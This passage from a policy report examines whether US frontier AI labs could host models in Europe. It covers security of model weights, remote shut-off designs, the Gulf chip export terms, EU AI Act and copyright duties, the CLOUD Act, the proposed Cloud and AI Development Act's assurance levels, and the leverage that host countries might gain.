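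A busy site therefore also needs to check the content of its traffic. A thief could hide pieces of the weights in answers that look ordinary. To detect this, the lab can rerun a sample of the questions and check whether the model would have produced those answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* develops a scheme of this kind, which aims to make secretly copying the weights take days or years instead of minutes or hours.

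None of this stops someone from walking out with a hard drive.

### Staff and buildings

The draft level 5 standard sorts employees into five tiers by their level of access to the weights. People in the top tiers are interviewed, as are their referees, and the company closely monitors those employees' use of sensitive systems. Two people have to approve critical operations. This makes it hard for one bribed technician to copy a model, but two people can collude, and someone with a clean record may come under pressure later.

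Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a private company can vet people well enough without government help. A European site would probably need the host state's security services to vet people for the most sensitive posts, and the US government would have to accept their judgement. That should be easier with Germany or France, which belong to NATO, than with neutral Austria.

The draft's building requirements draw on US rules for rooms where officials handle intelligence secrets. They include entrances that stop one person from following another in, shielding to contain radio signals that could reveal what a computer is doing, and enclosed racks for the machines that hold the weights. These are hard to add later, so a European government that wants to attract frontier weights should settle the security design before construction starts.

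Such a building would still be vulnerable to a missile. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data-centre facilities in the Middle East, and Amazon's servers in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) were still offline that summer, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reported that by September the UAE was revising its plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus because of the war. These attacks destroyed equipment and did not involve the theft of weights, but a lab that depends on a foreign site has to worry about both.

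### Location checks and remote shut-off

A lab or a government can check roughly where a chip is by having a trusted server send it a request that only that chip can answer, then timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes no more than four milliseconds, the chip must be within 400 kilometres of the server. A chip that replies that quickly to a server in Frankfurt cannot be as far away as Vienna.

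This is a good way to detect smuggled chips, but it does not show who is using a chip that is still in the right place, or whether someone has copied the weights from it.

The lab can shut off the model remotely by closing the operator's account, refusing to send the decryption key when the machines next restart, or withholding a permission that the model must renew every few hours. Engineers could also build a disabling function into the chip.

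A shut-off is most useful if someone captures the site, because the machines can no longer run the model once they need a new key. It does little against ordinary theft, since it cannot disable a copy that has already left the site. It also creates a new target, because a hacker who took over the lab's key server could cut off service to every customer in Europe.

### Security terms for the Gulf sites

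The Gulf projects are the best-documented case of the US government attaching security conditions to AI data centres abroad. In 2024 the Biden administration allowed Microsoft to send advanced chips to the UAE. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that the licence required Microsoft to keep out personnel from countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, and anyone on the Commerce Department's Entity List.

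CEPA's *Mideast AI Bonanza Risks Undercutting US Chip Controls* reports that G42, Microsoft's Emirati partner, also had to cut its ties with Chinese technology firms and engineers. It expresses doubt that the responsible US agency had the staff or money to enforce such terms.

Microsoft wrote in November 2025 that it and G42 had signed a binding agreement on cyber and physical security, export controls and customer checks, after close consultation with both governments. Microsoft was using its chips in the UAE to provide access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. That does not prove that Anthropic's weights were in the country, because a cloud company can pass requests to machines elsewhere.

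The same month, the Commerce Department let G42 and the Saudi company Humain buy chips on condition that they met what the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* called "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The statement did not specify the requirements, and the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) urged the department to publish them.

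G42 describes a closed computing environment, developed under the guidance of both governments, with staff screening, access controls and constant logging. It also intends to verify the location of its American chips and use cryptography to track what they are doing. Much of this was still a plan when G42 announced it, and the company has an incentive to describe its security favourably because it wants more chips.

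In July 2026, the administration dropped most of the conditions. Under the rule *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), the Emirati government and approved companies can receive advanced AI chips without a licence. Just Security argues that the US government has lost visibility and legal authority as a result, which may make it harder to protect model weights in the Gulf from cyber theft.

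Washington did keep one important condition for the two Emirati AI companies approved by the rule, which Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* identifies as G42 and its affiliate Core42. They must become US companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again to keep their status. The administration thus gave up detailed supervision of the sites but asked for American ownership, which would let it give the owners orders directly.

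### How an allied European site compares

The July rule put the UAE in the same favoured export group as Germany, France and Austria. According to the notice, BIS was enforcing its worldwide chip-licence requirement only for certain other groups of countries and for companies headquartered in places such as China. A European operator could therefore generally buy the chips without a licence, so Washington had no licence to attach security terms to.

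There is also no published American standard for storing weights in Europe. According to Shah and Feldman, the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have required data centres to keep weights on separate servers from other companies' data. The storage terms would have to come from the lab's contract with the operator, or from a licence for the weights if BIS required one.

In most respects, a site in Germany or Sweden is safer for weights than one in Abu Dhabi. It is further from the fighting, and the lab could go to an independent court if the government tried to seize its property. Amazon had a working copy of Fable 5 in Stockholm in June, apparently without a special agreement between governments.

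The UAE was willing to accept American supervision and reportedly even American ownership of its national AI company, whereas Pröll and other European politicians want hosting to reduce American control. Washington may therefore find a European site harder to approve than a Gulf site, even though it may be easier to protect from thieves.

### Who can stop the model

A key server in California that has to approve every restart would reassure Washington most. But it would leave Europe in the same position as on 12 June, because an order to Anthropic would still shut down the models, even with the weights in Frankfurt.

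If the European operator held the key, the service could continue through a dispute, but the operator's staff could also unlock and copy the weights, at least until the hardware improves.

Cryptographers can divide a key among several holders so that, for example, any three out of five can rebuild it. This is a good defence against a single corrupt employee, but it does not settle the dispute between governments. Washington can order the American holders to refuse, which would keep the model locked unless the European holders have enough shares to unlock it by themselves. A holder in Canada or Japan could have the deciding share, but then both sides would depend on that country.

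An operator that can run a model can currently also copy it. Better chips would prevent the copying, which would largely resolve the fear of theft, but they would not have addressed the fear Lutnick stated in June that foreign military intelligence might use the models.

Delaying the cutoff is more promising. The lab could give the operator permission to run the model for 30 days and renew it every week. If the renewals stopped, the operator could keep running the model for at least 23 more days. The June interruption lasted 19 days, so customers would have kept Fable 5 throughout. US export rules treat handing over a key much like handing over the technology it unlocks, so an order could forbid the renewals. But the order would take effect slowly enough for governments to negotiate.

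American officials would object that three weeks is far too long if the model is helping someone attack a power grid. The contract could make an exception, requiring the operator to stop at once if there was evidence of theft or serious misuse. A joint panel would decide what counted as evidence. The two sides would then argue about the panel, which is a narrower dispute than who controls the off switch.

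The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* proposes a permanent transatlantic working group on frontier AI where governments could resolve export-control disputes before they cause more friction. Such a group could supervise this kind of panel. The group would have little value if the US government could still bypass it with a private letter and 90 minutes' notice, so Washington would have to promise to take disputes there before acting.

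The American case for an instant shut-off is weaker in Europe than in the Gulf. The main security benefit of a shut-off is protection against someone capturing the site, and German or Swedish authorities are unlikely to seize a data centre by force. Without a shut-off, the US would mainly lose control over who uses the model, which Europe wants it to give up anyway.

### Whether more sites make the models safer

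Many American analysts think the United States should build more AI infrastructure with its allies. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends joint research on the security of frontier models and faster approval for allied investment in infrastructure. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, favours building secure data centres with partners in the Gulf and elsewhere, provided there are safeguards.

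Resilience is a good argument for hosting US labs in Europe. A lab with sites in several countries can keep serving customers after a power failure, a drone strike or a local ban on new data centres, and allied governments that depend on a site have a reason to help defend it. Keeping everything on a few American campuses would make each a more attractive target.

Extra copies of the weights protect against outages but increase the risk of theft. Suppose that in a given year, each of two sites has a 5% chance of being down at a particular critical moment and a 5% chance of having its weights stolen. If these risks are independent, the chance that both sites are down is 0.25%, while the chance that weights are stolen from at least one is almost 10%. The real risks are not fully independent, because a flaw in shared software could affect both sites at once, so the second site is less useful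 as a backup than the calculation suggests.

Brookings adds that a country hosting a large share of America's AI capacity would gain leverage in a diplomatic dispute, and that moving the capacity back to the US would be expensive. Leicht lists this leverage as a benefit for the hosts.

Brookings asks which models and tasks can go to which countries, and under what conditions. A sensible lab would probably start by hosting its widely available models in more countries, because their theft would do the least harm, and keep its most dangerous weights and its research in a few heavily protected places. This would give European hospitals and ministries a reliable service, but ENISA would still have to ask for access to the next model like Mythos.

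## European law that a hosted lab would face

The EU's AI Act covers any company that sells a model in the EU, so Anthropic already has to follow it even though it is based in San Francisco. A lab's location matters more for copyright and data protection law, which depend partly on where a company trains its models. It would matter most under the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA), a proposed law that would determine which cloud suppliers may serve European governments.

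### Duties under the AI Act

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, took effect on 2 August 2025. A developer must keep technical documentation, give businesses that build on its model the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. A developer based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it, which is the only one of these duties that moving to Vienna would remove.

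The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 computational operations. Every current frontier model almost certainly exceeds that threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model (including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour), reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. It must also protect the model and the machines that run it, whether those machines are in Europe or the US.

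Labs can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Independent experts drafted the code for the Commission in 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

The 2026 amendments mainly postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, which now start in December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The amendments left the main duties on general-purpose models in place, and the Commission's power to enforce those duties began on 2 August 2026 as planned. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

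The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more. If Anthropic's turnover stayed at its second-quarter 2026 level for a full year, the maximum fine would be about $1.4 billion. It is too early to know how strictly the AI Office will use these powers.

The Commission can also require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. A lab in Frankfurt could therefore receive shutdown orders from both Brussels and Washington. The European power is less alarming because the Act sets out when the Commission may use it, and companies can challenge its decisions in the EU's courts.

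If a European operator ran Claude under licence, Anthropic would normally remain responsible for the model under the Act. The operator would take over some of Anthropic's duties if it changed the model heavily. The Commission's guidance sets the threshold at changes that use a third of the computing power of the original training, so an operator that only added a cybersecurity filter would stay far below it.

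### Copyright and personal data in training

A lab copies enormous amounts of text to train a model, and where the copying happens generally determines which country's copyright law applies. American courts decide case by case whether such copying is "fair use". In June 2025 a federal judge in San Francisco held that Anthropic could train Claude on books it had bought, but could not keep a library of pirated ones. The company later settled for $1.5 billion.

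The EU instead has a written rule in its 2019 copyright directive. Anyone may copy works for "text and data mining" if they have lawful access to them, unless the owner has reserved that right, for example with a machine-readable notice on a website. This is clearer than fair use, but it lets each publisher refuse.

The AI Act narrows the difference, because a developer's copyright policy must respect those reservations, and a recital (an explanatory passage at the start of the Act) extends this duty to training anywhere. Lawyers dispute how far the EU can regulate copying that was lawful in California. The AI Office enforces the duty, but if a lab trained in Germany, German publishers could also sue it directly in a German court.

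Merely storing the weights in Europe may carry a copyright risk too. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled for GEMA, the German music-rights society, against OpenAI. It found that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics, so the weights contained copies that the mining exception did not cover. The same month, the English High Court held in Getty Images' case against Stability AI that a model's weights were not an infringing copy, because they did not store the pictures. Getty had already dropped its claim about training for lack of evidence that the training took place in Britain.

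If other German courts follow the Munich court's ruling, sending model weights to Frankfurt could bring the copies of protected works inside the weights under German copyright law, and a local operator could be liable for holding those copies. The operator would presumably ask Anthropic to cover that risk in the contract.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies when Anthropic serves people in Europe. If a European branch ran the training, the GDPR would probably cover all the personal data used, including data about people outside Europe. The lab would need a legal basis, usually a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the interests of the people concerned. European regulators accepted in December 2024 that AI developers can sometimes rely on legitimate interest, and in May 2025 a Cologne court allowed Meta to train on its users' public posts.

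Training in Europe is legal but riskier than in America. People can object to a company using their data or ask the company to erase it, and a lab cannot easily remove one person's data from a trained model. A cautious lab would train elsewhere and run inference in Europe, which would also suit the continent's smaller data centres.

### American demands for data in Europe

US authorities may be able to obtain what customers type into a model that a US lab runs in Europe. The CLOUD Act requires providers under US jurisdiction to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control", even if they store it abroad, when investigators have a warrant or another legal order. Congress passed the act in 2018, while Microsoft was fighting a US warrant for emails it kept in Dublin.

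Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has given American intelligence agencies a broader power, letting them compel American communications companies to help collect the messages of foreigners outside the United States without a warrant for each person.

European law can conflict with US court orders to hand over data. Under the GDPR, a foreign court's order is not by itself enough to justify sending personal data abroad, unless it rests on an international agreement such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. The EU's Data Act has a similar rule for non-personal data held by cloud companies. Britain has an agreement with the United States that lets each country's investigators request data directly from the other's providers. The EU has been negotiating one since 2019 but has not concluded it. A company that a US court orders to hand over data about customers in Austria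 may therefore have to break either US or European law.

A 2023 EU decision allows ordinary commercial transfers of personal data to American companies that join a certification scheme. Philippe Latombe, the French member of parliament who called the June order a "kill switch", had already challenged that decision in court. He lost in September 2025 and appealed.

The best-known statement on the conflict came from Microsoft. In June 2025, a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, the legal affairs director of Microsoft France, whether he could guarantee that the company would never pass French citizens' data to US authorities without French approval. He answered under oath that he could not, and added that it had never happened. A French ministry has little evidence that US authorities are reading its files through Microsoft, but no legal assurance that they won't.

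Encryption helps less with AI than with storage. A ministry that stores documents in an American cloud can encrypt them first and keep the key. But if it asks Claude to summarise them, the machine running the model has to process the unencrypted text. Chips that shield data during processing can limit who else sees the text, but they do not protect the copies that Anthropic keeps for safety review. An American warrant can compel an American company to hand over records it holds, wherever it stores them.

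### "Sovereign" clouds from American companies

American cloud companies have responded with products they call sovereign. Some of these remain under American ownership, including Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud and a version of Microsoft's ordinary cloud in which European staff supervise remote access.

In others, a European company runs American software. The French defence group Thales controls S3NS, which runs Google's cloud technology, and Orange and Capgemini own Bleu, which runs Microsoft's. Both ventures seek SecNumCloud, a French security label that sets technical standards and limits foreign shareholdings. S3NS obtained it in December 2025.

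The second design protects customers better from a US warrant, since the American company does not hold the data. It gives less assurance of continued service, because S3NS still needs updates from Google, and cloud software becomes insecure after missing a few months of updates.

In a recital to CADA, the Commission states that the providers' tailored offerings "do not address the core sovereignty issues" of foreign law and possible disruption. This rather sweeping criticism fits Amazon's product better than Thales's, and the proposal's detailed criteria are more favorable to joint ventures than the recital suggests.

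### CADA's help for data centres

The Commission proposed CADA on 3 June 2026, nine days before the June order, so it was not responding to the order. Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* says the shutdown drew more attention to the sovereignty agenda than any policy document could have.

The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) describes the problem as a shortage of computing capacity combined with dependence on foreign suppliers. European companies' share of the EU cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered, while three foreign companies control over 70%.

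The Commission wants to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years and meet all the EU's needs by 2035. Tripling the 2024 average of about 7 gigawatts would add very roughly 14 gigawatts, equivalent to 14 very large AI campuses.

Each country where companies are building data centres would have to designate at least one "acceleration zone" within six months of the law entering into force. The government would carry out the general environmental and planning checks for the zone in advance and issue a baseline permit. A developer would then need permits only for what the baseline does not cover, and the authorities would have 12 months to decide on a complete application.

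The baseline permit excludes the connection to the electricity grid, which has been the main obstacle at several European sites. CADA would deal with the grid less directly, by requiring governments to analyse each zone's future energy needs and make sure that grid operators plan for them. Governments would also have to prevent companies from reserving capacity in a zone speculatively, which could shorten the connection queues but would not add power lines.

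None of this depends on who owns the data centre, so Anthropic, or a developer working for it, could build in an acceleration zone on the same terms as a French company. The Commission could also name its site a "strategic project", which makes public funding easier to get. A project needs to meet two of five criteria, including supporting essential public services, helping to stabilise the grid, using European chips and relieving a serious local shortage of computing power. A large site with its own clean power and batteries in an underserved region might well qualify.

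The proposal's "leadership initiatives" are less open to an American lab. They would fund research in areas including efficient data centres, European cloud software, robotics and frontier AI. A frontier AI project could receive priority if at least three member states took part and pooled computing time, and the EU would at least match their contribution, subject to capacity on its public supercomputers. An American lab's European subsidiary might be eligible to join such a consortium, but the Commission's stated aim is to reduce dependence on foreign technology. The computing time would also be small by Anthropic's standards.

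### The four assurance levels

The most controversial part of the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (CADA) is a scale of four "Union assurance levels" for cloud services that public bodies buy. The table summarises the criteria in the Act's annexes.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | The provider itself | An independent auditor | An independent auditor | An independent auditor |
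| Location | Provider, equipment and customer data in the EU | Staff and technical support too | As level 2 | As level 2, with the data rule limited to sensitive data |
| Staff | No citizenship rule | EU citizens if the customer needs them | EU citizens | EU citizens |
| Foreign control of the provider | Allowed, with a guarantee about software flaws | Allowed if it cannot disrupt the service or reach the data | Barred, except from approved countries | Barred |
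| Software | Current security standards | List of components, code audits, blocks on remote interference, a plan for switching supplier | As level 2 | No foreign control over how components develop |
| Cybersecurity certificate | None specified | At least "substantial" | At least "substantial" | "High" |

At the first three levels, a customer can agree to exceptions from the rules on where its data is located. The scheme does not cover the origin of hardware, so a provider could reach level 4 with Nvidia chips.

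The guarantee at level 1 concerns countries that make companies report software flaws to the authorities before attackers are known to have exploited them. China has such a law. The United States has no equivalent general law, but the criterion also covers "practices". American labs now give their government early access to models that find thousands of software flaws. If the US government required labs to report those flaws to it first, an American-controlled provider could fail even the lowest level.

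All public bodies would have to buy at least level 1. National governments and EU institutions would assess which of their activities help to preserve public order, in areas such as health, energy, policing and defence. Those activities would need level 2, 3 or 4. The Commission expects most public services will not need the highest levels.

Level 3 has an exception for providers from "associated" countries, which the Commission could approve one by one. An associated country must have no measures to "compel the cloud computing service provider to degrade or disrupt" a service, and none that impede the supply of state-of-the-art technology. The June order is a clear example of a measure that would disqualify a country. The country must also give European cloud companies open access to its market and public contracts. The United States would struggle to meet the first two conditions, and the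 CLOUD Act would be a problem under a separate condition on access to data.

Britain or Japan would have a better chance, and the Commission discussed its plans with both while preparing the proposal. Anthropic's choice of host could affect which contracts it can win, because it would need this approval if it were controlled from London but not if it were controlled from Vienna.

### How the five hosting arrangements would score

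CADA defines a cloud service to include access to an AI system over the internet, but a recital excludes "the AI system itself and its underlying model". The levels would therefore apply to whoever delivers Claude to a public body, not directly to Claude. This favours arrangements in which a European company delivers Claude.

| Arrangement | Highest level it could plausibly reach | Main obstacle to going higher |
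|---|---|---|
| Lab-run servers in Europe | 1 | The lab or its American cloud provider can stop the service |
| European operator with the weights | 3, possibly 4 | The lab's influence through the contract; the status of the model |
| European training | That of whoever runs the service | The levels do not reward training in Europe |
| European subsidiary | 1, or 2 if the parent cannot overrule it | American ownership |
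| Relocated parent | 3 or 4 in theory | American investors, managers and operations |

**Servers run by the lab.** The worldwide routing that Amazon later adopted for Fable 5 in Europe would fail even level 1 unless the customer specifically asked for that routing. Amazon could fix this by restoring European routing. Anthropic's 30-day safety records would also have to stay in the EU, because level 2 forbids sending data generated by the service out of the EU "in any case". Level 2 also requires a provider under foreign control to prevent any foreign disruption. The auditor would ask for evidence that the provider is "unable to comply, legally, technically and operationally" with a foreign request to stop the service. After what happened in Stockholm in June, Amazon could not honestly give that evidence for this service.

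**Using a European operator** scores best, though the contract could lower the score. Auditors would consider both shareholdings and long-term commercial relationships that give another company similar influence. If the operator's whole business were selling Claude, and Anthropic could end the licence or dictate how it ran the service, an auditor might decide that Anthropic controlled it. An operator with many other customers and products, such as a large telecoms company, would run less risk of that finding.

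Level 2 and above also require the provider to block remote features in foreign software that could seriously disrupt the service. That would probably rule out a key server in California that has to approve every restart. Even a weekly renewal from Anthropic would be hard to defend, although it would give the operator three weeks' notice. Washington might demand a remote shut-off as a condition of letting the weights leave, and CADA would then bar the operator from any contract that required level 2. The US and the EU would have to resolve that conflict before the operator could serve a police force or a power grid.

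At level 4, no foreign company may control how the service's software components develop. Anthropic decides how Claude develops, so a service that uses Claude would fail this test if a model counts as a component. The recital suggests that it does not. But recitals only guide interpretation, and an auditor could reasonably object to checking a small open-source library for foreign influence while ignoring the model that writes every answer. Parliament and the Council should settle this in the law itself, because the answer determines whether any American model could be used for the most sensitive work.

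The criteria concern the service, so a model served by Amazon would score the same whether it was trained in Sweden or Virginia. Research done in Europe could still help a little when public bodies compare bids.

**A European subsidiary.** A subsidiary would have to show that its American parent could not make it stop the service or obey US sanctions and similar orders, such as the June letter. It would need trustees or a government veto to protect it in a dispute with Washington, and either could also bring it to level 2. American ownership would rule out level 3 unless the Commission approved the United States as an associated country.

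Moving its parent company's headquarters to Europe would not automatically make Anthropic European for this purpose. Auditors would trace every owner with at least 5% of the shares or votes, ask who appoints the board and check whether the company depends on particular lenders. Some of Anthropic's largest suppliers also help to finance it, so it is unclear whether it would qualify.

The staff rules may be even harder to meet. At levels 3 and 4, the personnel involved must be EU citizens, and the guidance for auditors suggests that this requirement could cover everyone with management control of the provider. Dario Amodei and most of his colleagues would not qualify. The June order also sorted people by nationality, although CADA applies the test to a provider's staff rather than its customers.

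The company would also have to separate its European business from any subsidiary in the United States. Its American staff could not access European customers' data or hold privileged accounts on the European systems. This separation might be practical for answering users' questions, but a lab that did most of its research in San Francisco would have to split its daily operations in two.

### Public contracts for an invited lab

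CADA therefore works against some of the offers European politicians might make to Anthropic. Leicht's list of incentives began with long-term government contracts, including in national security. Under the proposal, a country could persuade Anthropic to open a subsidiary and then be unable to use it for defence or policing where the risk assessment called for level 3 or 4. Pröll's offer of market access would also be worth less in the parts of government that most need a secure supply.

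The contradiction is smaller for ordinary administration. A well-run European service from an American lab could meet Level 1, and a tax office or school authority might need nothing higher. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, notes in *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* that the proposal works through risk assessments and procurement rather than excluding non-EU providers altogether.

A public body could still buy an unrecognised service if no reasonable alternative existed, if a similar tender in the past year had attracted no suitable bids, or if compliance would cost far too much. These exceptions matter for frontier AI because there may be no European equivalent. ENISA could argue that only Anthropic sells Mythos. But a ministry could not avoid the rules just by naming Claude in its tender, because the lack of alternatives must not result from an artificially narrow specification.

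When public bodies compare bids for innovative cloud and AI services, they would also have to consider "Union added value", such as research done in the EU or the use of European technology. The Commission suggests a maximum of 15 points out of 120, which could decide a close competition but would not make up for a poor product. Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, says these points could encourage global companies to do more of their work in Europe. A lab with a large research office in Munich would earn more of them than one that only rented servers there.

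The rules could later extend to private companies in critical industries. These companies may carry out the same assessments voluntarily, and the Commission could make the assessments compulsory in justified cases. A bank or private hospital group choosing a model in 2027 would have to consider whether it might face pressure to switch a few years later.

According to European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), several European organisations support CADA, while other organisations, mostly from outside the EU, find it discriminatory. The United States and the EU both belong to a World Trade Organization agreement that opens public contracts to foreign bidders. The Commission relies on that agreement's exception for public order, so the outcome of an American complaint would depend on whether the contract in question concerns public order.

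In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, written for the think tank Open Future, Irion and Warso (2026) argue instead that the law would probably preserve the status quo. They object that the Commission treats dependence on foreign suppliers as an information-security risk. Their criticism is persuasive for the many services that would need only level 1, where an American company could keep its business with fairly modest changes. It is less persuasive for levels 3 and 4, which would exclude the main American providers unless they worked through a European company.

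### Progress in Parliament and the Council

CADA is still a proposal. Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, have an equal say over it, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* summary. Parliament presented a report on the proposal on 11 November 2026, according to Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026). A week later, Parliament's researchers still listed it as legislation in progress. Neither institution appears to have adopted a final position by early December, and Covington expects the assurance levels to be a main point of dispute when the two negotiate.

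The Commission plans for most of the law to apply within a year of publication and has budgeted for a start-up phase from 2028 to 2030. Governments would have a year to complete their first risk assessments, and public bodies would have up to 12 more months to change provider. If the institutions agreed on a text in mid-2027, some ministries could keep an unsuitable service until mid-2029. A lab deciding in 2026 where to build would not know the final rules.

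### Whether European law attracts or deters labs

The history of the AI Act supports Pröll's offer of legal certainty. Developers had a year to prepare for the duties on general-purpose models and another year before fines began, compared with 90 minutes in June. Companies can also plan around the Act's published threshold of 10^25 operations, while American export law no longer has such a threshold.

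The AI Act applies to Anthropic as long as it has European customers, so the company would bear much of the compliance burden whether or not it moved. This weakens the common argument that labs stay away because of the Act. A European base might even make compliance easier, because the staff who deal with regulators would be closer to them.

Labs have sometimes gone without those customers for a while. Anthropic opened its Claude website to the EU in May 2024, about ten months after launching it in the United States and Britain. That summer Meta kept its newest image-capable models out of the EU, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. But Fable 5 was available from Stockholm on its first day in June 2026, when the Act's duties were already in force. European rules evidently do not prevent a lab from launching promptly, at least once it has done the legal work.

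The argument that European law would deter labs is stronger for training models than for running them. A lab that trained in Europe would give publishers and individuals new ways to sue it, and would gain little that it could not get by running a finished model there. OpenAI's retreat from its data centre in north-east England, which Shehadi linked partly to uncertainty about copyright, suggests that labs consider this legal risk. But Britain is outside the EU and its copyright law was still undecided at the time, so the example is better evidence about the effect of unsettled rules than of strict ones.

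European law is also still changing. The amendments to the AI Act mostly favoured companies, but CADA would let the Commission change the criteria for the four assurance levels without a new law and require it to review them at least every 18 months. Covington warns that cloud companies would face considerable uncertainty until governments finish their risk assessments, and that countries might demand different assurance levels for similar work.

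The most useful concession to a lab that wants to sell to European governments might be a firm answer to a narrow question, such as whether a European operator running Claude can qualify for level 3, and for how long. Lawmakers could give that answer while they are still negotiating CADA, and it would cost much less than a data centre.

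## Whether hosting would give Europe dependable access

European law can determine which services a ministry may buy, but it cannot make an American lab supply them. Supporters of hosting think data centres in Europe could, because a lab that depended on them would have something to lose by cutting Europeans off. How much this would help depends on who decides to cut off access, and why.

### The argument for leverage

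The argument starts from the labs' shortage of computing power, which has already driven Anthropic to rent from a direct competitor. A country with a large site and enough electricity can therefore offer something the labs badly want.

Once a data centre is running, the host government can shut it down by cutting the power or closing the building. Suppose Anthropic has promised Austria every new model on the day Americans get it, and then leaves Austria out of a launch. Leicht would have Austria respond by threatening to shut down Anthropic's data centre there. A shutdown would deprive the lab of computing capacity and let down every customer it serves from that site, so the lab would have a strong reason to keep its promise. He thinks a lab's staff, share listings and intellectual property in the host country would give the government similar leverage.

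He compares hosts to members of OPEC, the oil exporters' group, which have often resisted pressure from superpowers despite holding single-digit shares of world oil supply. Hosts would have similar power only if their machines served a frontier lab, because no global market would be affected if the French government turned off its own data centres.

AI Frontiers relies more on business interest than on threats. It argues that a lab that needs European sites, staff and revenue will treat Europe as a partner, and that a US restriction becomes less likely because American companies would lose too much. It cites as a precedent Washington's decision to let Nvidia sell chips to China because the market was so important. Anthropic says its revenue from Europe, the Middle East and Africa rose more than ninefold in a year, according to Birchall (2026), in *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going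 to be’*.

In a July interview with the non-profit 80,000 Hours, Leicht described a deal he calls "compute-for-access". A country helps a lab build a large data centre, ideally a gigawatt within one to two years. In return, the lab guarantees in writing that the country's market will get the same models as the American one. If Washington then plans a restriction, the lab and its chip supplier ask for an exemption for the host country to protect their contracts and data centre capacity abroad. Leicht trusts this lobbying more than deals with the US government itself.

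Nobody had signed such a deal when he spoke. Norway's negotiations with OpenAI began before guaranteed access seemed urgent, and the UAE struggled even to get permission to import the chips.

### How far the comparison with oil holds

OPEC's members have long supplied more than a quarter of the world's oil, and some keep spare wells they can open or close. Unlike oil left in the ground, which keeps most of its value, an AI chip left idle for a year loses much of its value because newer chips have overtaken it. A host could therefore withstand a short shutdown much more easily than a long one.

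On the other hand, the labs have so little spare capacity that even a small loss would quickly hurt them. A lab would pay about $16 billion a year in rent for a one-gigawatt site, by the estimate used earlier. A 19-day shutdown, as long as the June interruption, would waste roughly $830 million of that rent, before counting lost sales. That is enough to make a company hesitate to favour its American customers, but it is small compared with Anthropic's revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or with what a lab would lose if Washington stopped its American machines.

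Closing a data centre would also hurt the host country's own users. On 12 June Anthropic's older models kept working, and European companies went on using them. A government that had closed a data centre in protest at losing Fable 5 might have cut off its own hospitals and banks from Opus 4.8. The threat of closure would be more believable if the site mainly served customers elsewhere, but then it would do less for local users in normal times.

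### When the lab's own government gives the order

A European host's leverage over a lab is useful when the lab has a choice. If capacity is short and Anthropic wants to serve American customers first, the host could credibly object, and the company could change its mind. In June, however, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply and faced criminal penalties if it didn't, so a host that punished it for obeying would have been punishing the wrong party.

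Ballesteros and Lundblad (2026) argue in *Keeping Europe's Technological Choices Open* that being a major customer gives Europe influence over commercial suppliers that want to keep its business, but less influence when a government acts on security grounds. The same seems true of hosting the labs on a large scale.

Leicht himself made the bluntest version of this objection five days after the order, arguing in *The Moonshot* (2026) that neither mutual dependence nor economic self-interest really constrains the current administration, which leaves allies without a dependable supply of American models. He still considered access deals the best available option, as a hedge that would fail in some scenarios. In March he had written that leverage is a matter of degree and that every bit of friction helps.

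Washington could respond to a shutdown in Europe by withholding Nvidia chips or pressuring the American cloud companies that run much of Europe's ordinary computing. Leicht also expects pressure in unrelated fields, such as tariffs and intelligence-sharing over Ukraine. Britain has already faced a mild form of this. It had a technology agreement with the United States that covered data centres, and in December 2025, Leicht says, American negotiators brought food standards into the talks.

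The reply is that the labs would lobby for exemptions, which are not hard to obtain for trusted allies if someone involved has a reason to ask. The June episode gives this some support, since Anthropic met officials almost daily and the controls were lifted within three weeks. But while more foreign partners give a lab more reason to lobby, they also give officials more to worry about, which can lead to restrictions. Leicht's interviewer, Tom Reed, cited a Wired report that the administration had acted partly because Anthropic gave Mythos to SK Telecom, a South Korean company that officials alleged had ties to China.

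Hosting could also deepen the dependence it is meant to reduce. Chatham House warns that aligning with one superpower is no hedge, because it relies on that superpower remaining willing and able to provide access. AI Frontiers found in June that American models were not yet deeply integrated into Europe's public administration, which limited the harm from the restrictions. A country with a Claude data centre and a contract it trusted would be less likely to lose access, but it would probably build far more of its administration around Claude and so suffer more if access ended.

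### If the June order was not about Europe

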